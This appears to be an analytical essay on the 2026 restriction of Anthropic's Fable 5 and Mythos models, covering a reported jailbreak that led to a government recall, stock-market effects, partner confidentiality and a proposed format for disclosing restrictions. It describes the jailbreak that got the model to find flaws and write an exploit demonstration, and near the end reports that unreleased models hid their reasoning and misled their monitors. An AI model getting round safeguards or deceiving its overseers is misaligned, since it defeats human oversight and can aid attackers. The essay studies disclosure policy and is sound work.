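The two sides describe the following day differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat", gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no further details. Officials say they had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information during those calls but did not promise to pull the model.

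The formal letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

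Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". It said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the report showed a level of ability that other public models already had. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

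Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but the letter largely supports its complaint. The government hadn't published the letter, which became public only when news organisations obtained copies. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. A legal analysis, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It also points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns users from a defined group of countries, while the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

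### The reasons officials gave afterwards

Officials then supplied more reasons, mostly through anonymous interviews. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the most direct public account. He wrote on X that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company for not taking the request seriously enough. In the same report, the two sides disagreed even on minor facts. One official said that Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat, while a source close to the company said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch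 within 15 minutes.

An official gave a different reason on the day of the order. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If that was the main concern, fixing one jailbreak would not have been enough.

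Others pointed to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the order to worries that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency (NSA) had pressed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to the approved list of 111. The Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Anthropic reportedly cut off a telecommunications company quickly when the government asked.

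The administration and Anthropic also had a history of bad relations. Earlier in the year, the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance from a Pentagon contract. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner said the government's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about whether the order was based on objective security concerns.

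Several of these explanations could be true together, but an observer can't judge them by counting the people who endorsed them. Officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". At least five other companies also called the administration before the shutdown, according to Axios. Their agreement would be strong evidence if the agency and the companies had tested Fable 5 themselves, but it would add little if they were all reacting to Amazon's report. The government has not said whether they ran their own tests.

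Amazon has said very little beyond a spokesperson's statement to reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, and noted that an unnamed source had told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model.

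Amazon's warning is more credible because the company has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. An investor is less likely than a competitor to raise a false alarm about a company. But this suggests only that Amazon was sincere about what it found, and Jassy may not have expected his remarks to lead to a recall.

### What the tests of the Amazon report established

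Most outside experts who commented were sceptical. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She regarded the results as the ordinary defensive work that security teams need from such models. She had a better basis for her opinion than most commentators because she had read the report, but she got it from Anthropic. She was also one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". The number of signatories counts for less as evidence about the report, because most of them had presumably not read it.

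Anthropic published its own findings on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5*. It reported that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company's first statement had mentioned the flaws but not the code. Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

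In April, critics of the Mythos announcement said that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic was now making that argument about Fable 5, and its version was stronger because the government was acting on a specific report and Anthropic had tested the results in it. If a Chinese model can already produce those results, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 does little to prevent those particular attacks.

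The tests don't show how far the bypass could have gone. Other models can match what Amazon's researchers obtained, but a more determined user might have obtained more. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the model's special cyber abilities and reached only into a safety margin of probably harmless requests blocked as a precaution. Outsiders can't check this claim, the most important one for the recall, without seeing the technique. Publishing it while the gap was open would have been unwise.

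Anthropic closed the gap with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the original finding was as minor as Anthropic says, this added disruption for legitimate users brings only a very small gain in safety.

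### How the restriction ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to named US organisations. An excerpt from Lutnick's letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, shows the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

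In his public explanation on X, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). In Fortune's account, he did not say what had been wrong or which change had fixed it.

The reversal fits almost every explanation, so it should barely change an observer's view of which one is true. If officials were concerned about the jailbreak, the new classifier dealt with it. If they wanted time to harden their own systems, they got 18 days. If they were worried about who had Mythos, the list of approved organisations addressed that. And a government that had misread the evidence or acted out of hostility might have welcomed the classifier as a way to back down.

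DW later reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which is less likely if the administration was simply punishing Anthropic. But Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had treated as a reason for a recall.

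Commerce did not answer questions on the record until July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because a letter of this kind did not require it.

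Kessler's answers contain nothing that would help an attacker. The government could have said on 12 June which agency had assessed the risk, whether it had tested the model itself and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. The disclosure result applies to omissions like these. By 18 June, members of Congress had written to the department to ask what legal authority it had (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

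Lawyers disagreed about how good that authority was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called it plausible but said the facts remained unclear. The *Harvard Law Review* essay found it "novel and uncertain", mainly because a user who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives the underlying technology. A weak legal basis gives outsiders one less reason to assume that somebody examined the decision carefully, but it doesn't show that the danger was unreal, since officials in a hurry may use whatever power is available.

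The public evidence indicates that Amazon found a genuine bypass and that other models could produce the results it obtained. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse. Based on what officials have made public, a worldwide recall looks out of proportion to the finding.

### Experiments on reasons and trust

The government might have faced less suspicion if it had explained itself at the start. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether giving reasons makes people more willing to accept a decision, though not with restricted AI models.

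The closest match is *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), a study by Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues. Participants read invented accounts of representatives making a decision at a school. The accounts differed in how much of the process the people affected could see and whether they got a justification afterwards. Openness could make participants more willing to accept the procedure, but a careful justification after a closed meeting usually did about as well as letting people watch the whole process. Full openness did better only when the representatives behaved almost ideally, by debating the merits and listening to each other.

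This result is encouraging for a developer that can't let outsiders observe its deliberations. However, the representatives in the study could state their actual reasons, and a school decision involves no dangerous information. A developer with hazardous evidence can often give only part of its justification, and the experiment did not test whether a partial justification works.

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues compared vague and open messages more directly in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). In preregistered experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read specific information about its good or bad features.

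Openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories. Acceptance of a decision and trust in whoever makes it can therefore move in opposite directions. A developer that admits its evidence is incomplete might persuade fewer people that the restriction is right but be more believable the next time.

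The comparison with AI has limits. Health authorities had no safety reason to be vague, so participants could reasonably read vagueness as evasion. Someone who accepts that a software flaw is dangerous to describe might be more forgiving of a vague explanation. People could also choose whether to take the vaccine, whereas a restriction removes a choice.

A label such as "national security" also raises the question of whether a reason needs any content at all. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested this at a photocopier for *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter asked each of 120 people about to use the machine for permission to go first. For a small job of five pages, 60% agreed when the experimenter gave no reason, 94% when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the experimenter gave the empty reason "because I have to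 make copies".

When the request was for 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped: 24% of people agreed with it, the same as with no reason, while 42% agreed with the real one. The groups were small and the favour was trivial, so the exact figures are weak evidence. But the pattern suggests that people examine a reason more closely when they have more to lose by agreeing. A brief label may be enough for a user who loses one answer from a chatbot, but it is less likely to satisfy a company that has lost a model it depends on.

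None of these three experiments measured whether people trusted good decisions more than bad ones. A persuasive explanation could have raised acceptance of a bad decision as easily as a good one. A better test for AI restrictions would give participants a mix of justified and unjustified refusals, vary what the developer discloses about each, and record how often people tell them apart. If disclosure raised trust in both kinds equally, it would benefit the developer without helping the public judge which refusals are justified.

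## Effects on share prices, customers and those not told in advance

Claude Mythos Preview moved share prices twice in two weeks, first when a leak revealed the model before Anthropic announced it, and again after the company explained why it was restricting access. Comparing the two episodes gives a rough test of whether an explanation calms investors.

### The leak of March 2026

On Thursday 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing an unreleased model called Mythos. Its source was a draft blog post, one of about 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had accidentally left open to the public (Sharecast News, 2026). The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*). A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic was testing a new model, but the company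 had not yet published test results or a list of partners.

Shares in security companies fell the next day. VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful AI model* relays Bloomberg's closing figures. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in many security companies, lost 4.5% and had its lowest close since November 2023. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each lost more than 5%. Some early reports gave larger falls because they used prices from before the market closed. One such report, by Maliarenko and Saifutdinova for the news site Oninvest, put the fund's fall at 6.1% and CrowdStrike's at as much as 7.8%.

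Investors had some explanation. The leaked draft also mentioned a plan to share test results with security companies before release, so that they could improve their defences. But Anthropic had not chosen to publish the draft, and it came with no evidence that outsiders could examine.

### Separating the news from the market

The whole market fell that Friday, so security shares would probably have fallen somewhat even without the leak. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 1.7% as investors worried that the Iran war would disrupt oil supplies, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026).

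Economists estimate the effect of a piece of news by calculating an abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return that the market's movement predicts:

Abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the return on the share or fund, and M is the return on the market. Beta (β) is how much the share or fund usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. Analysts estimate both from daily returns before the event. Daily alpha is usually close to zero, so a quick calculation can leave it out.

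If we assume the security fund has a beta of 1.2, the market's 1.7% fall would account for a loss of about 2.0% (1.2 × 1.7%). The fund lost 4.5%, so its abnormal return was about −2.5%. On this estimate, a little under half of the fund's fall came from the general market.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the market had lost only 1%, the abnormal return would have been −3.3%. With the correct market figure, a beta of 1.0 gives −2.8% and a beta of 1.5 gives about −2.0%.

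An abnormal return of −2.5% may also not be very unusual. If the fund's daily return typically differs from the prediction by 1.5 percentage points in either direction, a gap this large would occur by chance on roughly one trading day in ten. The timing of the fall, one day after the Fortune report, is better evidence than its size that the leak mattered. The method can't separate the effect of the leak from the effect of any other news about security companies that day.

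### The fall that followed the explanation

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on Tuesday 7 April, and security shares rose at first. CrowdStrike gained 6.2% in its best day in more than six months, and Palo Alto Networks gained nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Anthropic had named both as launch partners. Reuters reported in *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026) that optimism about a ceasefire between the United States and Iran overshadowed worries about AI on Wednesday.

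Cybersecurity shares fell on Thursday 9 April. CrowdStrike closed at $394.68, Palo Alto Networks at $166.99 and Zscaler at $122.21, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. The table compares that day with the session after the leak.

| | 27 March, after the leak | 9 April, after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Down more than 5% | Down 7.5% |
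| Palo Alto Networks | Down more than 5% | Down 3.9% |
| Zscaler | Down more than 5% | Down 11.4% |
| Cloudflare | Down 3.4% | Down 8.6% |
| Broad US market | Down 1.7% | Up |

The market rose on 9 April, so a company whose shares normally move with it had a worse abnormal return than the fall shown in the table.

By 9 April Anthropic had published test scores, described patched flaws and given CrowdStrike access to the model, yet CrowdStrike's shares fell about as far as they had after the leak, or a little further. This is evidence against the view that explaining a restriction prevents a market shock.

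The evidence is weaker than the table alone suggests, because the explanation came before Tuesday's rise as well as Thursday's fall. Leaving out Wednesday, CrowdStrike gained 6.2% and then lost 7.5%, a net fall of 1.8%, while Palo Alto Networks ended roughly level. Other news also affected software shares on Thursday. *Software stocks selloff* (2026), an Investing.com report, mentions a new model from Meta, Anthropic's new tools for building AI agents, and comments by Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling prices. *AI Disruption Jitters Return*, in the newsletter markettradersdaily, reports that an analyst's downgrade had also hurt Zscaler's shares. Nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen if Anthropic had restricted the model without giving a reason.

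### What investors feared

Investors may have sold because they expected AI to take business from security companies. The best evidence comes from February, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws. CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell around 11% on the first full trading day afterwards, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis* by CSIS, a Washington research centre. Secrecy can't explain that fall, because Anthropic was selling the product.

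The pattern of losses in March and April also points towards competition. On the morning of 27 March, Tenable was down 8.3% and CrowdStrike 5.4%, according to Sharecast News. Tenable helps companies find and manage software flaws, which was closer to what Mythos Preview could do than CrowdStrike's business was. The losses reached well beyond security specialists on 9 April, when a fund of software companies fell 3.9%. Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026) attributed the year's decline to concern that AI products would reduce demand for older companies' services.

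A fear of cyberattacks fits less well. Attacks would threaten banks, hospitals and many other businesses, but the broad market rose on 9 April. The attacks should also give customers a reason to buy more protection. During the March sell-off, Joe Taigai, a portfolio manager whose funds held several security companies, asked why the best security companies would not fight the threat (quoted by Maliarenko and Saifutdinova). Investors could still have feared that new attacks would defeat the products these companies already sold, and VPNCentral's summary of the press coverage suggests that some did.

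Uncertainty about Anthropic's claim may have added to the March fall in share prices. If it had been the main cause, prices should have recovered once the company published evidence. The two launch partners' shares did recover on 7 April, but they may have risen because investors valued the partners' early access. Anthropic's evidence also left much uncertain, since the company withheld the details of nearly all the flaws.

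Share prices then rose sharply. By 21 May the Global X fund had gained 26.1% for the month, its largest monthly rise since its launch in 2019, and CrowdStrike had gained 45.9%. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026) attributed the rally to businesses spending more on defence in response to the new threat. Fortinet, another security company, had reported quarterly revenue of $1.85 billion, when analysts expected $1.73 billion. Benzinga's explanation came after the fact, and Fortinet's managers also credited demand from new AI data centres, but it suggests that the investors who sold in April had misjudged how customers would react.

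Competition is therefore the best-supported explanation for the falls, although several causes probably contributed. If a model really will reduce a company's future sales, the company's shares should fall when investors find out, and secrecy only postpones the fall. A developer can do more to prevent misunderstandings, by describing precisely what the model does, and to keep some people from learning the news before others.

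### Who heard first

Anthropic told selected officials and companies about Mythos Preview before it told the public. Nolan cites an Axios report that the company privately warned senior US officials the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. A small group of vetted customers was already testing it at the time of the leak. The launch partners must also have known before 7 April, because the announcement that day included a statement from CrowdStrike's chief technology officer.

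Early notice that such a model exists gives maintainers time to fix their software, but it is also commercially valuable. A security company with early access can redesign its products months ahead of a rival. Anyone who knows about an announcement in advance could also profit by trading shares, which is one reason securities law restricts the use of inside information. Nothing in the reporting on Mythos suggests that anyone traded on advance knowledge.

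Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos. Workers and Watchdogs Need a Seat at the Table*, argued that the warnings should not have been limited to large companies. European banks were among the organisations that wanted access to Mythos but lacked it, and Tech Brew noted that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were offering them alternatives. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, on the weaknesses the model had found.

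### Terms that stopped partners from warning others

In May 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that confidentiality agreements prevented the programme's partners from telling other organisations about critical flaws they had found with the model. He asked Anthropic to cancel that part of the agreements. His office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) reprints the letter.

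Gottheimer argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos, for example, should be able to warn smaller organisations that rely on similar software, many of which might never get access or be able to afford it. He accepted some vetting of who received the warnings. He also asked OpenAI to make sure that members of its own restricted programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, could share what they found.

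His objection concerns a harm that developers can easily miss if they consider only what attackers might learn. Once a partner has protected itself, the flaw is no longer urgent for that partner, but other users of the same software remain exposed. In the cost model, F is the time until a fix is in place, and a confidentiality agreement can leave it short for a partner and much longer for everyone else.

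Wider sharing also carries a risk, because each new recipient might leak the information. If 50 organisations know about a flaw and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. With 500 organisations it is over 99%. A warning should therefore contain only what the recipient can act on. A small hospital may need to know which product to disconnect or update, but rarely how the attack works.

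Anthropic loosened the terms that month. It began telling partners they could generally disclose their involvement and use their judgement in sharing findings, advice, tools and code, according to a Reuters report summarised in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). Cloudflare soon reported finding in its own tests that the model could combine several minor flaws, which maintainers might otherwise have left unfixed for years, into one serious attack.

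Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but the timing is unclear. Tech Brew dated the letter to Monday 18 May, and Reuters reported that same day that Anthropic had begun informing partners the week before. Anthropic may have heard his concerns earlier, or it may already have been changing the terms. Anthropic said it made the change because the programme had matured since the partners first asked for confidentiality. It also faced competition from a more open programme. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* noted that OpenAI had just announced Daybreak, which let anyone apply to have their code scanned.

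If the partners did ask for the agreements, some of the secrecy may have protected their reputations as well as their users. A company has an interest in controlling news about flaws in its products. The same agreement can serve both purposes, so outsiders who know only that it exists can't tell how much of the secrecy was needed for security.

### What a recall costs customers

Partners who signed those agreements knew their access came with conditions. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had bought an ordinary commercial product, which the US government's directive took offline for about 18 days in June 2026.

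The public accounts of the shutdown mostly cover the dispute between Anthropic and the government, and contain little about refunds or the losses of particular customers. A hypothetical business that pays $200 a day for a model, and earns $1,000 a day from work that depends on it, would lose $18,000 in earnings if it simply waited for 18 days. A refund of its fees for those days would return $3,600, a fifth of the lost earnings.

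The business could move to another model instead. Suppose switching costs $8,000 in engineering and testing, and the replacement recovers $800 of the $1,000 lost each day. If the business switches immediately, the 18-day outage costs it $8,000 plus $200 a day, or $11,600. If it waits ten days, hoping the service will return, and then switches, it loses $19,600, which is more than the $18,000 it would lose by never switching. In this example, switching is worthwhile only if the outage will last more than ten days after the switch.

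A customer therefore needs to know how long the restriction is likely to last, even if the reason must stay secret. In June an anonymous official spoke of a few weeks, which gave customers little to plan on. An official public estimate would have helped them decide whether to switch, and would probably not have helped an attacker exploit the model.

The direct damage from the Fable 5 recall was probably limited. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Recalling a model that companies had used for a year would be far more disruptive, because customers would have had time to build their software around its behaviour and many would be looking for a replacement in the same week.

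The recall also showed customers that they could lose a leading American model in a single evening. A news article on the website of Liccardo's office said the unexplained order had "shaken trust around the world" in the dependability of American AI. Customers can reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier ready, but they must then pay to test and maintain two systems. If the second supplier is also American, a similar order could cut off both models.

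The burden was also uneven. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, some American partners in Project Glasswing kept access to their preview version throughout. The first easing of the order favoured US organisations.

### The November 2026 report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published another account of dangerous models that outsiders could not examine, citing more than two dozen sources on safety worries inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that employees were debating whether to keep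 future models for internal use only, and that some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

With two dozen sources, it is unlikely that only a few unhappy employees were concerned. The sources are weaker evidence about the models themselves, since many may be relying on the same internal tests. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a fair objection to treating non-release as a complete answer when the worry is that the developer can't control the model.

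Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq exchange five days earlier, at an offer price of $83. On the day of the Axios report they fell 6.5% to $81.91, their first close below that price, while the Nasdaq composite index fell 1.5%. These figures come from *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*, a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times. With an assumed beta of 1.2, the abnormal return would be −4.7%, but the shares had traded for only four sessions, far too few to estimate a beta.

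The matching dates do not show that the report caused the fall. The shares had also fallen on the previous two trading days, including a Monday when most of the market rose. The Journal's article attributes the fall to the number of shares on sale, their high price and doubts about spending on AI, and does not mention the Axios report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* adds that, according to a filing late on Monday, Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had each sold shares worth over $280 million. To isolate the effect of the Axios report, an analyst would need to know at least the minute it was published and how the price moved immediately before and after.

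The listing changes who bears the cost of a restriction. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it was privately owned, and the visible losses fell on shareholders of other companies. Now withholding a model can reduce Anthropic's own share price. That makes a refusal more believable, but it also gives executives a stronger reason to release a model they have doubts about. Some employees told Axios they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, while the company's spokesperson said Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

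## Statements that say what is claimed, on what basis and what is withheld

Some facts that outsiders need about a restriction, such as who tested the model and when the developer will reconsider, would be useless to an attacker. A developer or government could publish those facts with every restriction, in a short notice with a fixed format (a "claim-status statement").

The form combines parts of two academic proposals from 2026, a scale Anthropic drafted for grading jailbreaks, and some laws' rules for redacted documents. It is not an established standard.

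### The eight fields

| Field | What it states | What a reader can check | What it might leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ability or failure behind the restriction, and the model version | Whether the restriction fits the claim, and whether later events contradict it | The field of danger, and sometimes the class of target |
| Status | How firmly the developer holds the claim, in a word from a fixed scale | Whether its conduct and later statements match the word | How close the model is to a dangerous level |
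| Kind of evidence | Internal test, outside test, incident, third-party report or forecast, and how much of it | Whether evidence of that kind could support the claim | Which approaches the testers tried |
| Who has checked it | Each reviewer's name and what they saw | Whether the reviewers are independent and know the subject | The field of danger, if the reviewers are specialists |
| What is withheld and why | The categories of missing material, with a reason for each | Whether each reason fits its category | That the material exists and is worth stealing |
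| Who is affected | The users and tasks covered, and what remains available | Whether the restriction covers them, and whether it reaches further than the claim | Where the safeguards draw the line |
| Review date | When the developer will reconsider, and what would change its mind | Whether the review took place | How long a flaw may stay open |
| Appeal route | Who hears a challenge and how soon they answer | Whether challenges get answers | Little, unless the replies explain individual blocks |

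The claim should be specific enough that people outside the company could eventually refute it. They could do that for "this model builds working attacks on major web browsers without human help", but not for "this model is too dangerous to release". A specific claim also gives attackers more information, so a developer may have to name only the general area of danger.

Descriptions of evidence often leave out who checked it. Anthropic says members of Project Glasswing used its Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). That number deserves more weight if an outside firm verified the flaws than if the members did, and Anthropic could name the verifier without revealing anything about the flaws.

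Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens by explaining that the full internal version contains proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that may still change. Only the risk of helping attackers is a safety reason for withholding material. Readers need to know which reason applies to each gap in the text, and labeling the gaps would tell them at almost no risk.

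A developer can also describe in some detail who is affected by a restriction. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has three tiers, and Help Net Security reports what each one permits, who may apply and roughly how long a decision takes. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each operation per level of access. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34.

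These figures show applicants how much the tiers differ without revealing to attackers how the operations worked. They are weaker evidence of whether Defense Access is adequate for its purpose, because Anthropic intends that tier for jobs such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, not for running multi-stage attacks.

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published long lists of the tasks its safeguards should block, such as work on ransomware, and those they should allow, such as debugging. A programmer whose debugging request is blocked can therefore tell that the block was probably a mistake. Anthropic also said it would block riskier professional work, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), until it had better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. This gave a condition for reviewing the restriction, but no date. Outsiders could later see some progress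 towards meeting that condition, because Red Team Access lets approved organisations do penetration testing.

### Five status words

A status word is most useful when the developer has already set a threshold to measure against. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that twelve companies had published policies on evaluating and reducing severe risks by December 2025. Developers' own announcements suggest a scale of five such words.

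| Status | When a developer should use it |
|---|---|
| Threshold reached | Its tests show that the model has crossed a line it drew beforehand |
| Treated as reached as a precaution | It has not settled the question but applies the safeguards anyway |
| Cannot be ruled out | Its evidence does not exclude the danger |
| Reported but unverified | Somebody has reported a problem that nobody else has confirmed |
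| Not reached | Its tests place the model below the line |

OpenAI's claim about its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra became firmer in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, Reuters reported. On 1 September, it named Astra as its first model to cross that threshold, according to Axios. If OpenAI had only called the model dangerous on both dates, readers would not have known about the change.

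Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary safeguards because the model was "sufficiently far below" the relevant threshold for chemical and biological risks, though Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross that threshold soon. In May 2025 it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it had determined whether that model had crossed the threshold. Describing safeguards as a precaution makes clear what the developer is doing. "Cannot be ruled out" describes only what the developer knows, so a developer that uses that phrase should also say whether the safeguards apply.

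The phrase "reported but unverified" suits findings that come from outside. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the discovery that led to the Fable 5 shutdown as "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", which gives the reported scope without confirming it.

"Cannot be ruled out" is the easiest of the five to misread. It may follow from alarming test results, or merely from a shortage of tests. Suppose testers make n attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. A standard statistical method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true success rate that runs from zero up to:

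Upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If all 10 attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 28%, and if all 100 fail, it is 3.7%. A statement should therefore give the number of attempts next to the status. Even a large number of attempts can mislead if real attackers are more skilled or persistent than the testers.

Readers also need to know which version of the threshold a developer used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. If the company had written "not reached" before and after that change, the two statements would have referred to different thresholds.

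Some developers rate risks with words such as "low" without defining a threshold for them. In August Anthropic raised its rating of a group of smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Neither rating has a stated probability, but readers can look up the incidents and judge whether raising the rating by one step was enough.

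### A template for recording each restriction

AI safety researchers face the same problem as developers when their evidence is hazardous. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes eight principles, including transparency, independent checks and explicit accounts of uncertainty. Under these principles, researchers would normally publish their code, data and tests, and would have to document any exception.

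The code offers four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with the dangerous parts removed, share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders, or announce the restriction and the reasons for it now and release the material later. Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, compares this to drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

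For each restriction, a committee would complete and sign a template with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce the danger.
4. Which level of disclosure applies.
5. A date or condition for considering broader release.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to reject the restriction. The committee includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. When a claim will be used to justify a deployment or a government decision, Navaie asks for a standing body with recorded minutes, whose chair attests that the members completed the template in good faith. Anyone may challenge a restriction, and a partly new committee then reviews it.

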